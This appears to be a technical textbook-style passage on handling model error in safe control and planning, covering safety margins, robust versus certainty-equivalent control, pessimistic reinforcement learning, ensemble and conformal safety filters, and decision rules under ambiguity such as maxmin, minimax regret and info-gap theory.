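The formulas suggest that a wider margin is always safer but somewhat reduces performance. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to drive to a series of goals without touching any hazards. The robot planned with a world model learned from recorded data and used a learned barrier function with *α* = 0.05. Younger varied the buffer around the hazards from 0 to 0.5 m and ran 30 episodes at each setting. An episode ended at the first violation.

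On the easier task, with eight hazards, violations fell from 57% of episodes without a buffer to 7% with a 0.5 m buffer. Average reward peaked at 1.9 with a 0.1 m buffer and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 m. On the harder task, with ten hazards and ten fragile vases, violations fell from 37% without a buffer to 13% with a buffer of 0.1 or 0.2 m, but rose to 43% at 0.5 m. The average reward at 0.5 m was negative, so the widest buffer was worse than none for both violations and reward.

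The likely reason is a lack of space. At 0.5 m, the areas the robot had to avoid on the harder task would add up to about 36 m² if they did not overlap, but the course measured 16 m². On the easier task, the figures were 12 m² and 9 m². As the buffer grew, the share of steps at which the planner detected that it had no safe plan close to its current one rose from 0% to 26% on the harder task. It had no fallback for such steps, so it carried out a plan that broke the barrier condition. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations followed a plan that the model had predicted to be unsafe. Stopping the robot at those moments might have prevented many of these violations.

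The experiment included six world models, three for each task. For five of them, the main planner had the fewest violations at 0.1 or 0.2 m, and only the sixth showed steady improvement up to 0.5 m. Still, 30 episodes is a small sample, and the rise from 13% to 43% is a rise from 4 violations to 13. The buffers were also small by the worst-case formula. With *α* = 0.05, even a 0.5 m buffer covers one-step errors of only up to 2.5 cm.

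Younger also tested whether a stronger planner would exploit errors in the model, by comparing the predicted reward for each plan the robot carried out with the reward that followed. Every planner overestimated the reward, by about 2.1 when planning ten steps ahead, which is more than the best average reward per episode on the easier task. But the main planner, which refines its plans using the model's gradients, overestimated no more than planners that only try out random action sequences. Younger attributes the overestimate to how the agent learned to value the situation at the end of a plan. All the planners share this source of error, so it gives a stronger planner little extra to exploit. The test did not cover predicted distance to the hazards, so planners could still exploit errors in the barrier.

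A margin has little effect on performance if the system is rarely close to its limit. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) describes a controller that must keep a laser-heated material below 800 K. The model's error was below 13 K in 95% of cases, so the controller aimed to stay below 787 K. The true temperature never exceeded 800 K on any of three paths, and average laser power changed by less than 0.5%, because the lower limit only affected the temperature peaks. For aerial robots that work together, *Sensitivity-Based Tube NMPC for Cooperative Aerial Structures Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a margin calculated from uncertain parameters substantially reduced failures in a difficult manoeuvre. Tracking accuracy was similar, but planning took longer.

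Tests on real machines that vary the margin are harder to find. Fici and colleagues gave their balancing robot brief electrical disturbances of up to 1.4 V while it was driving. It recovered at 0.5 m/s but fell over at 1 m/s, where the disturbances pushed it outside the set of states from which simulations predicted a recovery. In these runs the robot did not use their tube, which allowed for disturbances of only 0.075 V. The runs therefore show that the robot had less room to recover at the higher speed, but not how much the tube would have helped.

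### Fixed safety factors and computed probabilities

Engineers often set margins without calculating the effect of each error. One way is to use a safety factor, the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the largest load it should meet in service. US rules generally require a factor of 1.5 for airliners. A stability margin can also be a safety factor. For example, a rule that every loop must tolerate a doubling of its gain sets a factor of two, and Doyle's example would fail this rule for every choice of weights.

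The main objection to fixed safety factors is that the same factor can mean very different risks. Suppose a beam has to carry 100 kN and beams of its type have an average strength of 150 kN. If their strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 kN, one beam in 3.5 million is too weak. If the standard deviation is 20 kN, one in 160 is. Similarly, if an agent's model has a one-step error of 0.1 m, a margin of 0.5 m is just enough when feedback shrinks deviations by 20% per step, but the agent needs 2 m when feedback shrinks them by 5%.

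Engineers can instead choose an acceptable probability of failure and calculate the margin from it. This makes the margin larger where predictions are less certain, but the probability must apply to the whole period of operation, not to a single prediction. The laser's margin of 13 K covers 95% of errors. Suppose the other 5% all make the material more than 13 K hotter than predicted. If the material were predicted to be at the 787 K limit on 100 occasions, with independent errors, it would almost certainly exceed 800 K at least once. For a 99% chance of never exceeding 800 K, the margin would have to cover 99.99% of errors, which is about 29 K if they are normally distributed around zero.

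Such figures depend heavily on the shape of the distribution, especially in the tail, where it is hardest to measure. The beam with a standard deviation of 10 kN has a one in 3.5 million chance of failure only if strengths are normally distributed. If engineers know just the average and the standard deviation, the chance could be as high as one in 26. They may need to test a very large number of beams to tell these cases apart.

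A computed probability also leaves out causes of failure that are missing from the data. The military rules quoted by Lehtomaki and colleagues require stability margins to cover modelling mistakes, wear, manufacturing tolerances and maintenance errors. A fixed factor gives some protection against all of these without an estimate of how likely they are. But it adds margin only to the quantity it is applied to. Extra braking distance, for example, would not have made the Uber car's software predict that Elaine Herzberg would cross the road.

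The two methods work better together. Designers can calculate the margin needed for the errors they have measured, then enlarge it by a fixed factor to cover errors they have not measured. If the enlarged margin does not fit in the available space, enforcing it anyway may cause more violations, as it did on the harder navigation task. The agent then has to slow down, get better feedback or a better model, or stay out of that space.

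## How cautious to be when the error can be estimated

An agent that learns its model from data can usually estimate how wrong the model is. For example, braking tests that suggest a deceleration of 8 m/s² also indicate whether the true figure could be 7 or 5. The agent can act as if the estimate were true, which is called certainty equivalence, or it can use a robust policy, which works for every model that the data have not ruled out. A robust policy protects the agent when the estimate is poor but performs worse than necessary when the estimate is good, so the better choice depends on the size of the error.

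### Trusting the estimate or guarding against its error

Control theorists have compared ignoring the error with guarding against it most precisely for the linear-quadratic regulator, a control problem with linear dynamics and squared costs for deviations and effort. Let ε be the largest error in the estimated effects of the present state and the action on the next state. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the average cost of a certainty-equivalent agent, which treats its estimates as exact, exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most a constant times ε². Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, designed a robust policy whose extra cost is at most a constant times ε. With enough data, the certainty-equivalent agent therefore has the better guarantee. But it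 is only sure to keep the system stable when ε is much smaller than the robust policy requires.

Suppose that, for some system with model error ε, the performance loss is at most 100ε² with certainty equivalence when ε is below 0.05, and at most 2ε with the robust policy when ε is below 0.25. The two bounds are equal at ε = 0.02, where both are 0.04. Certainty equivalence has the smaller bound when the error is below that. At ε = 0.001, for example, its bound is 0.0001, compared with 0.002 for the robust policy. As ε approaches 0.05, the bound for certainty equivalence rises to 0.25, while the robust policy's rises only to 0.1. From 0.05 up to 0.25, only the robust policy has a guarantee.

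A system with one state shows where the square comes from and why it fails for larger errors. Suppose a deviation *x* grows by a factor *a* per step, random disturbances keep adding to it, and the agent corrects it by −*kx*. If *k** is the best correction, then

extra cost = constant × (*k* − *k**)² / (1 − (*a* − *k*)²)

The cost is flat near its minimum, so a small mistake in *k* adds very little to it. An error of ε in the estimate of *a* shifts *k* by an amount roughly proportional to ε, and the extra cost grows with the square of that shift. But as *a* − *k* approaches 1, the point at which the correction no longer makes deviations shrink, the denominator goes to zero and the cost goes to infinity.

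*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the true value of *a* is 1.05, effort has a weight of 1,000 and deviations have a weight of 1. An agent that estimates *a* as 1.01 chooses a correction of 0.042. In its model, deviations shrink by about 3% per step, but in reality they grow by almost 1%. A simple way to be cautious is to design for the highest value of *a* that the error allows. The table gives the extra cost in this system with and without this caution, for the least favourable estimate within the stated error.

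| Largest error in the estimate of *a* | Trusting the estimate | Designing for the highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.02 | 26% | 21% |
| 0.03 | 193% | 38% |
| 0.04 | Unstable | 56% |

Caution becomes the lower-cost option at an error of just under 0.02. The extra cost in the cautious column also falls faster than the error, by a factor of more than three when the error halves from 0.01 to 0.005. Fujinami and colleagues prove that a robust policy can achieve the ε² rate if it minimises the largest gap between its own cost and the best possible cost for each model in the set. The contrast between ε² and ε therefore came partly from the earlier analysis. The remaining disadvantage of robust design is a larger constant in the bound, which can exceed that of certainty equivalence by a factor of roughly the number of unknown parameters. Fujinami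 and colleagues suspect that this gap is real but have not proved it.

Experiments show more clearly that certainty equivalence needs a small error to work. Dean and colleagues simulated a slightly unstable system with three states and estimated its dynamics from 60 short trials. In 100 repetitions, the certainty-equivalent policy stabilised the true system only about 80 times. When it did, it often performed better than the robust policies. But there was no warning when it was going to fail, whereas the robust procedure has no solution if the uncertainty is too large, which serves as a warning. For an agent that could cause harm, such a warning may matter more than better performance.

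Domain randomisation, a common technique in robotics, is a compromise that chooses the policy with the best average performance over many models drawn from the plausible range. Fujinami and colleagues tested it on the same three-state system with 500 repetitions. Domain randomisation and robust design both stabilised the system with less data than certainty equivalence. As the data increased, domain randomisation caught up with certainty equivalence, while robust design still performed worse. These results assume that the true system is linear and that the plausible range contains it, so they do not cover structural error.

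### Why a hard limit changes the rate

The ε² rate requires a cost that is flat near the best policy. Suppose a chemical reactor works best at 90 °C, and the loss is the square of the distance from that temperature. If the reactor is safe up to 100 °C, an agent whose model is off by 1 °C loses 1, and one whose model is off by 0.1 °C loses 0.01. This is the ε² rate, and neither error takes the reactor past its safety limit. But a safety constraint often moves the best safe policy to a point where the cost is not flat.

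If the limit is 80 °C, the best safe temperature is 80 °C, with a loss of 100. An agent that trusts its model aims for 80 °C. If errors in either direction are equally likely, it exceeds the limit half the time, however accurate the model is. A more accurate model only makes the overshoot smaller. To be safe despite an error of up to 1 °C, the agent has to aim for 79 °C, which raises the loss by 21. With an error of up to 0.1 °C, it can aim for 79.9 °C, which raises the loss by about 2. Making the model ten times as accurate therefore reduces the loss added by caution by a factor of about 10, compared with a factor of 100 when the limit is too high to affect the choice of temperature.

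Quadrupling the data typically halves the errors in an agent's estimated parameters. This reduces the loss from certainty equivalence to a quarter, but it only halves the safety margin and the performance given up for it.

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied an agent that must keep a one-dimensional state within limits while it learns the dynamics. They point out that no first action can be guaranteed safe without some prior bound on the dynamics. Given such a bound and a safe policy to start with, their agent works out what it would do if its estimate were true, then adjusts the action just enough to be safe for every model within ε of the estimate. This shifts each action by an amount proportional to ε, and the performance lost per step is at most proportional to ε. A better method might lose less,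 although in the reactor example no method that guarantees safety could do so.

The constraint also helps this agent learn. If an agent always applies the same correction −*kx*, the state and the action always change together, so its data show only their combined effect. To separate the two effects, the agent has to add random variations to its actions, and its error ε then shrinks only as 1/*t*^(1/4), where *t* is the number of steps. When a safety limit often forces the agent to depart from its usual correction, the limit provides this variation, and ε shrinks as 1/√*t*. The constrained agent loses about ε per step, compared with ε² for the unconstrained one, but its faster learning offsets this, and both lose about 1/√*t* per step.

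In the second part of the work, Schiffer and Janson (2025) used this to prove that the total extra cost over *T* steps grows no faster than √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors. If the limit is so loose that the agent rarely reaches it, the agent learns more slowly but also rarely loses performance to caution, so the total grows at the same rate. No method can achieve a lower rate in general, even without constraints. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, by Li, Das and colleagues (2021), had reached a rate of *T*^(2/3) for systems with several dimensions. Over 10,000 steps, √*T* is 100 and *T*^(2/3) is about 464.

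Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, achieved √*T* regret in several dimensions by blending an optimistic policy with one already known to be safe. The optimistic policy is the one that would perform best under the most favourable plausible model. The agent uses as much of it as it can while still satisfying the constraints under the least favourable plausible model. However, the constraints allow a stated probability of violation at each step, which designers have to set low enough to keep the risk acceptable over the whole run.

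### Pessimism in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning agents often face models too complicated for these formulas, but they can apply the same caution by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. In 2020 Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed this for model-based learning in a method called MOPO:

penalised reward = predicted reward − *λ* × estimated model error

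The constant *λ* converts an error in the predicted next state into a possible loss of value. Let *U* be the total penalty that a policy collects when it runs in the model, and let its penalised value be its predicted value minus *U*. If the penalties are large enough, the policy's real and predicted values differ by at most *U*. Its penalised value is then at most its real value and at least its real value minus 2*U*. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest penalised value, the real value of that policy is at least any other policy's real value minus twice the other policy's *U*.

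Suppose the best policy is worth 80 but leads through poorly known situations, with *U* = 30, and a more familiar policy is worth 70, with *U* = 5. Subtracting 2*U* gives a guarantee of 20 for the best policy and 60 for the familiar one, so whatever the cautious agent picks is worth at least 60. A certainty-equivalent agent has no such guarantee, because it may pick a third policy that looks excellent only because the model has no information about it.

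The guarantee matters most in offline learning, where the agent must learn from a fixed data set and cannot test its beliefs before it acts. Suppose one action has succeeded in 80% of 10,000 attempts, and the data also contain four attempts at each of 100 other actions, whose true success rate is 50%. There is a 99.8% chance that at least one of these succeeded in all four attempts, so an agent that picks the highest average will almost certainly choose a worse action. If it subtracts 1/√*n* from each average, where *n* is the number of attempts, the first action scores 0.79 and an action with four successes out of four scores only 0.5. Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved in 2021 that with suitable penalties, an offline agent's loss depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, however poorly they cover everything else.

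Worst-case planning puts the caution into the model instead of the reward. In a robust Markov decision process, each state and action has a set of possible probabilities for the next state, and the agent calculates values with the rule

value of a state = highest, over actions, of the lowest, over the set, of (expected reward + *γ* × average value of the next state)

For example, suppose a delivery robot earns 10 on a fast route and 9 on a slow one, and loses 100 if it crashes. Its model predicts a crash probability of 0.5% on the fast route and 0.1% on the slow one, so the average rewards are 9.45 and 8.89. But the robot has rarely used the fast route, and the true probability there could be as high as 3.5%. On the slow route it is at most 0.2%. The worst-case averages are 6.15 and 8.78, so the robust planner takes the slow route.

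If the set contains every distribution within a distance ε_T of the model's, the worst distribution moves a probability of ε_T/2 from the best next states to the worst next state. Worst-case planning therefore resembles a penalty that is larger where a mistake would be more harmful. A penalty based only on the size of the error would be the same for an error about a bus timetable as for an equally large error about a cliff edge.

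Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that such problems are nearly as easy to solve as ordinary ones if the sets for different states and actions are independent. But in practice the same error often affects many states and actions. Suppose a car brakes at a fixed but unknown rate between 5 and 8 m/s², with an obstacle ahead and another car close behind. With independent sets, the planner may assume that the car brakes weakly as it approaches the obstacle and strongly a moment later, when the other car is about to hit it from behind. No single rate could produce both, so the planner is guarding against something that can't happen. Using a set in which the rate is the same throughout avoids this, but finding the best policy is then computationally hard in general.

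In current agents, the penalty usually comes from an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where the models disagree, the agent treats their predictions as uncertain. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues use this disagreement to filter the simulated experience from which an agent learns. Their method flags a simulated state if the disagreement is unusually high for a prediction that many steps ahead, and discards the whole simulated sequence if too many of its states are flagged.

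After 100,000 training steps in the driving simulator CARLA, their agent drove an average of 502 m, compared with 391 m for DreamerV3, the system they built on. Its crash intensity was also higher (3,064 against 2,449), perhaps only because it drove farther. Crash intensity per metre was about the same, so the filter did not clearly make the driving safer. The agent was also rewarded for entering situations where the ensemble disagrees, so this comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

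Pessimism does not always help performance. Ni and colleagues' agents did well on robot locomotion without an uncertainty penalty. They fell behind in the mazes, where the data had poor coverage and a penalty should in theory matter most.

### What too much caution costs

The risk that a worst-case planner assumes grows with the horizon in the same way as prediction errors. If ε_T is 0.01 and failure is among the possible next states everywhere, the planner assumes a 0.5% chance of failure at each step, even if every step is actually safe. An agent that has to keep the failure probability below 1% would then reject any plan longer than two steps. Designers can shrink the set of possible next states by ruling out those that are physically impossible, but this requires knowledge that the agent may not have.

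In robotics, the best-known result of excess caution is the freezing robot problem, which Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person could be over the next few seconds and looks for a path that avoids all those places. Suppose two people stand in a corridor 4 m wide, one 1 m from the left wall and the other 1 m from the right. Each is half a metre wide, and the robot's uncertainty about each position grows by half a metre per second in each direction. After 1.5 seconds, the two people could be anywhere across the width of the corridor. The robot cannot find a safe path, so it stops, although people walk through such gaps all the time.

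Predicting each person more accurately would not fully solve the problem. Trautman and Krause argue that in a dense enough crowd, a robot would freeze even with perfect predictions of each person, because there would be no gap to pass through. People get through crowds because others make room for them. Leaving this response out of the robot's model is a structural error, and widening the uncertainty around each prediction makes the freezing worse. In 488 later runs in real crowds, Trautman and colleagues found that a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. Ignoring cooperation made the robot less safe as well as slower.

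Whether stopping is acceptable depends on where the agent is. A warehouse robot that stops too often delivers late. A driverless car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, so its designers cannot treat stopping as a safe default.

### When an ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

All these methods need a reliable estimate of the error. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement provides one. They trained a world model on images from 1,500 simulated drives in which a simple car had to avoid an obstacle. They then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training.

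One of the safety filters they tested, UNISafe, treats a situation as unsafe if the members of an ensemble disagree by more than a calibrated threshold. In the slippery zone, the disagreement hardly changed and stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. When the researchers mapped the disagreement across positions and headings, it was not noticeably different inside the zone than outside.

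All members of the ensemble had learned from the same drives, so if the car always moved 1 m per step in training, every member predicts 1 m and the disagreement is close to zero. When the car moves 1.5 m instead, every prediction is half a metre short. Disagreement measures how much the training data leave undetermined, so it can reveal that the agent is in unfamiliar territory, but not that the world has changed in situations the training data covered.

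ACoFi, another filter in the test, adjusts its threshold according to how consistent its safety estimates are from one step to the next. It also failed, because the estimates came from the same wrong model and consistently indicated that the car was becoming safer for several steps after it entered the zone. By contrast, the difference between the predicted and observed states rose sharply as soon as the car started to slide.

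### Adjusting caution to observed errors

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses this observed difference. World models of this kind compress each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state. The filter also has a learned safety value, which estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from then on. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one it infers from the new observation, and adds this error to a record.
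2. It sets a radius large enough to cover most of the errors in the record.
3. It predicts the next latent state and searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value.
4. If that value is at or below a threshold, a separate safety policy takes over from the agent.

The radius is set by adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that aims for a chosen miss rate, the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius. The researchers chose 20%, so the radius starts as the 80th percentile of the recorded errors. The method raises the percentile by 4 points after every miss and lowers it by 1 point after every step without one. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. Five misses in a row take the percentile from 80 to 100, at which point the method would allow an error of any size.

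A filter that allowed for errors of any size would always intervene, so the radius has an upper limit. To set this limit for a simulated robot arm, the researchers recorded 100 calibration runs and found the 90th percentile of the errors in each. They chose a limit that this percentile stayed within in about 95% of the runs. The radius starts at the limit because the filter has no record of errors at first, and it shrinks if the model proves accurate.

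Cao and Bansal prove a guarantee for this radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, there is a probability of at least 95% that over *T* steps

share of steps with an error beyond the radius ≤ 20% + 10% + 17/*T*

The 20% is the target, the 10% allows for the upper limit on the radius, and the last term covers the time the method takes to adapt. The total is 47% for 100 steps and 32% for 1,000 steps. The settings for a real robot arm were looser, with a probability of 75% and a share of 45% + 17/*T*.

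This guarantee covers errors and does not limit the probability of an accident. The misses could all occur in the few seconds when the robot is close to failure. Even when the radius covers the true state, the learned safety value may be wrong there. The proof also assumes that the new run is statistically like the calibration runs, but a slippery zone or the filter's own interventions can make it differ. Without the upper limit on the radius, the 20% target would hold in the long run for any sequence of errors, but only because the radius could become infinite. The researchers state that the filter reacts to errors and does not provide a formal guarantee of safety.

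The evidence for safety is therefore experimental. In the slippery zone, Cao and Bansal's filter intervened early and steered the car away from the obstacle, while the other filters let it crash. The simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. Cao and Bansal then made the model's predictions wrong by changing the time step or delaying the camera images. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate. It had far fewer failures than ACoFi or a filter that does not adapt, but more than UNISafe.

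UNISafe achieved this by repeatedly stopping the arm, because its ensemble disagreed so often on this more complicated task. Many runs therefore ended without success or failure. In the car experiment, the ensemble's disagreement had been too low to keep the car safe. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished than before, partly because the arm's ordinary policy had not learned how to resume after an intervention. They argue that an unfinished run is less serious than a failure because the robot can try again. This is true for an arm working near a vase, but may not be true for every robot.

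In a hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented a significant number of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. Each filter had only 20 failures to prevent in each condition, so differences of a few could be chance. UNISafe also had less opportunity to freeze in these replays, because the arm followed a recorded sequence of movements instead of choosing new ones.

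Observed errors are more reliable than disagreement, but they cover only the predictions the agent has already tested. A car driving at a steady speed on an icy road may predict its own movement perfectly for an hour. Its braking estimate could still be wrong by a factor of five, and the recorded errors would not show this until the car braked.

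## Deciding when the size of the error is unknown

To choose a safety margin or a robust policy, an agent needs an upper limit on its model's error, or data to estimate one. In an unfamiliar situation it may have neither. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, but they can recommend different actions.

Suppose a driverless truck has to take supplies to a village on the far side of a frozen lake. It can cross the ice with a full, half or light load, or take the shore road, which is safe but slow. Its world model predicts what will happen on thick ice and on thin ice, but whether the ice is thick or thin is unknown. The payoffs in the table are the value of the delivery minus any damage to the truck. Each of the last four columns shows the actions' scores under a different rule, with the best score in bold.

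| Action | Thick ice | Thin ice | Average if thick ice is 90% likely | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Penalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 20 | −40 | **14** | −40 | 45 | −33.1 |
| Half load | 14 | 0 | 12.6 | 0 | **6** | 6.7 |
| Light load | 10 | 4 | 9.4 | 4 | 10 | **8.5** |
| Shore road | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** | 15 | 5 |

### Four rules and four choices

An agent that maximises expected utility gives each model a probability and picks the action with the highest average payoff. If thick ice is 90% likely, it picks the full load. But the 90% may be little more than a guess, and if the probability is below 87%, the half load has the higher average payoff.

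Maxmin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the action with the best worst case, which here is the shore road. Gilboa and Schmeidler generalized the rule in 1989. Their agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and scores each action by its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution, the truck takes the shore road. If it contains only those that put the probability of thick ice between 60% and 95%, the half load scores highest, at 14 × 0.6 = 8.4.

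Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from assumptions about rational preferences, the most distinctive of which is uncertainty aversion. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a bet that pays 10 on thick ice and a bet that pays 10 on thin ice. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, it has a 50% chance of winning whatever the ice is like. An uncertainty-averse agent likes the coin toss at least as much as either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all their assumptions behaves as if it had a set of probability distributions and judged each action by its expected utility under the worst one for that action. The set is derived from the agent's preferences, so a designer can't use the theorem to decide which set to give an agent.

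*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares this rule with a more demanding one, which prefers an action only if its expected payoff is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The half load beats the light load and the shore road at every probability from 60% to 95%. But the full load is better than the half load above 87% and worse below it, so the demanding rule does not rank these two. Maxmin always gives an answer, but it ignores every distribution except the worst.

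Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the action whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an action's payoff and the best one available in the same situation. On thick ice the half load earns 6 less than the full load, and on thin ice it earns 5 less than the shore road, so its largest regret is 6, and no other action has a smaller one. The robust policy that Fujinami and colleagues analysed for linear systems follows the same rule. A drawback of the rule is that removing an option it would not have chosen can change its choice. If the truck is too old to carry a full load, the best payoff on thick ice falls to 14. The largest regret is then 5 for the half load and 4 for the light load, so the choice changes from the half load to the light load.

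The fourth rule comes from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted it from control theory. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe an agent that has a reference model but fears that the data come from a somewhat different one. It scores an action as

lowest, over alternative distributions, of (expected payoff + *θ* × distance from the reference)

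The distance is relative entropy, which is the sum over all outcomes of the outcome's probability in the alternative times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the reference probability. The constant *θ* represents trust in the reference model. The table uses *θ* = 3 and a reference of 90% thick ice. For the half load, the most damaging alternative has a 92% probability of thin ice, which gives an expected payoff of 1.1 and a penalty of 5.6, for a score of 6.7. For the light load, the most damaging alternative has only a 45% probability of thin ice, because the truck's possible loss is smaller.

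The rule approaches expected utility as *θ* grows and maxmin as *θ* shrinks to zero. In this example, the truck takes the full load if *θ* is above about 125, the half load if it is between about 4.6 and 125, the light load if it is between about 0.4 and 4.6, and the shore road if it is lower. *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016) contrasts this rule with fixing the greatest permitted distance, which makes the agent guard against the same set of models whatever it plans to do.

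Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, relate the agent's confidence to the statistical plausibility of the alternatives. Suppose the 90% comes from 20 winters, two of which had thin ice. If the true probability of thin ice were 45%, the chance of seeing two or fewer such winters in 20 would be less than one in a thousand. A *θ* of 3 is therefore overcautious unless the climate has changed. Hansen and Sargent also distinguish doubt about how likely each model is from doubt about the models themselves. In the truck's case, the 90% may be wrong, and so may the thick-ice model's prediction of what a full load will do. According to *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, the alternatives for this second kind of doubt need only be statistically close to the original model, so the agent does not have to specify the form of the error.

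Defenders of expected utility point out that each of these choices is best under some set of probabilities. The half load has the highest average if the probability of thick ice is between 50% and 87%, the light load if it is between 17% and 50%, and the shore road if it is below 17%. Theorems in statistics show that, generally, if a rule never picks a clearly inferior action, some set of probabilities would justify its choices. An agent could therefore state its probabilities and do without the other rules. But if it has no grounds for choosing between 40% and 90%, it gains little from learning that each figure would justify some choice.

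### How wrong the best estimate can be

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, requires neither a probability nor a limit on the error. The agent starts from its best estimate and decides on the lowest payoff it would accept. For each action, it then calculates

robustness = largest *h* for which the payoff is acceptable at every value within *h* of the estimate

and picks the action with the greatest robustness.

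Suppose the truck estimates that the ice is 60 cm thick. A full load needs 50 cm, a half load 40 cm and a light load 30 cm. If the ice is thinner than the load needs, the payoff falls to the figure for thin ice.

| Lowest acceptable payoff | Most robust action | Error it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Full load | 10 cm |
| 12 | Half load | 20 cm |
| 8 | Light load | 30 cm |
| 5 | Shore road | Any |

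The method shows how much less error an agent can tolerate when it requires a higher payoff. If the truck must achieve a payoff of 12 instead of 8, it can tolerate 10 cm less error. Engineers have applied info-gap theory to cracked beams and to buildings in earthquakes, and conservation biologists have used it to plan how to protect the endangered orange-bellied parrot. Calculating how far a car's true braking power can fall below 8 m/s² before the car hits an obstacle is the same kind of analysis.

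Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and persistent critic of info-gap theory, objects that it considers only values near the estimate, even though Ben-Haim presents it as a theory for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose the ice could be anywhere from 0 to 200 cm thick and the 60 cm estimate is a wild guess. The truck needs at least 50 cm of ice, while an icebreaking ferry that can carry the full load gets through ice up to 80 cm thick. The ferry tolerates an error of 20 cm and the truck only 10 cm, so info-gap theory favours the ferry. But the truck would succeed over 150 cm of the possible range and the ferry over only 80 cm.

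Sniedovich also showed that the calculation is a form of maxmin, and that control theorists already knew it as the stability radius, a tool for small disturbances. Ben-Haim denies that it is a worst-case method. An ordinary worst-case analysis considers every possibility, and if the possibilities have no limit, every action may look equally disastrous. Info-gap theory instead measures how far things can go wrong before the result becomes unacceptable. Its defenders add that the estimate is the best information the agent has, so it is useful to know how wrong it can be.

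Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and the defenders are right that the number is useful, but the number doesn't settle the choice by itself. Somebody still has to judge whether 20 cm is a large or small error for this estimate, which requires some idea of how large the errors usually are. A reliable ice radar can provide that idea, but a guess can't, and the calculation doesn't show which of the two the truck's estimate came from.

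### Mistakes that end the learning

An agent can often do better than any of these choices by finding out more first. Suppose the truck can drill a hole, which lowers its payoff by 1, then take the full load over the ice if it is thick and use the shore road if it is thin. Its payoff is then 19 or 4. With a 90% probability of thick ice, the average is 17.5, compared with 14 for driving straight onto the ice. Drilling has the highest average for any probability between 7% and 98%. It also has the smallest regret, at 1, and the best penalised score, at 10.7, so it is the best choice under three of the four rules. Under maxmin, the shore road is still best, because in the worst case the truck loses 1 by drilling and has to take the road anyway.

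Drilling helps because it shows how thick the ice is while the truck can still stay off it. Driving onto the ice with a full load would also show this, but too late. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that avoiding irreversible choices now has value when information will arrive later, even for someone who does not mind risk. An agent that compares only the average payoffs of acting today leaves this value out.

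Most theories of learning by trial assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which. If it tries the wrong one, it learns this too late to switch, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

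Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can always return to earlier states, or that somebody periodically resets it. Others judge the agent only by its performance from its current state onwards. By that standard, an agent that has entered Hell performs perfectly, since every action there is equally bad. These assumptions suit a simulator but not a real car, because driving well after a crash does not undo the damage.

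### Asking someone who knows

An agent that can ask for help can learn about a dangerous action without trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses an agent that, at each step, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability.

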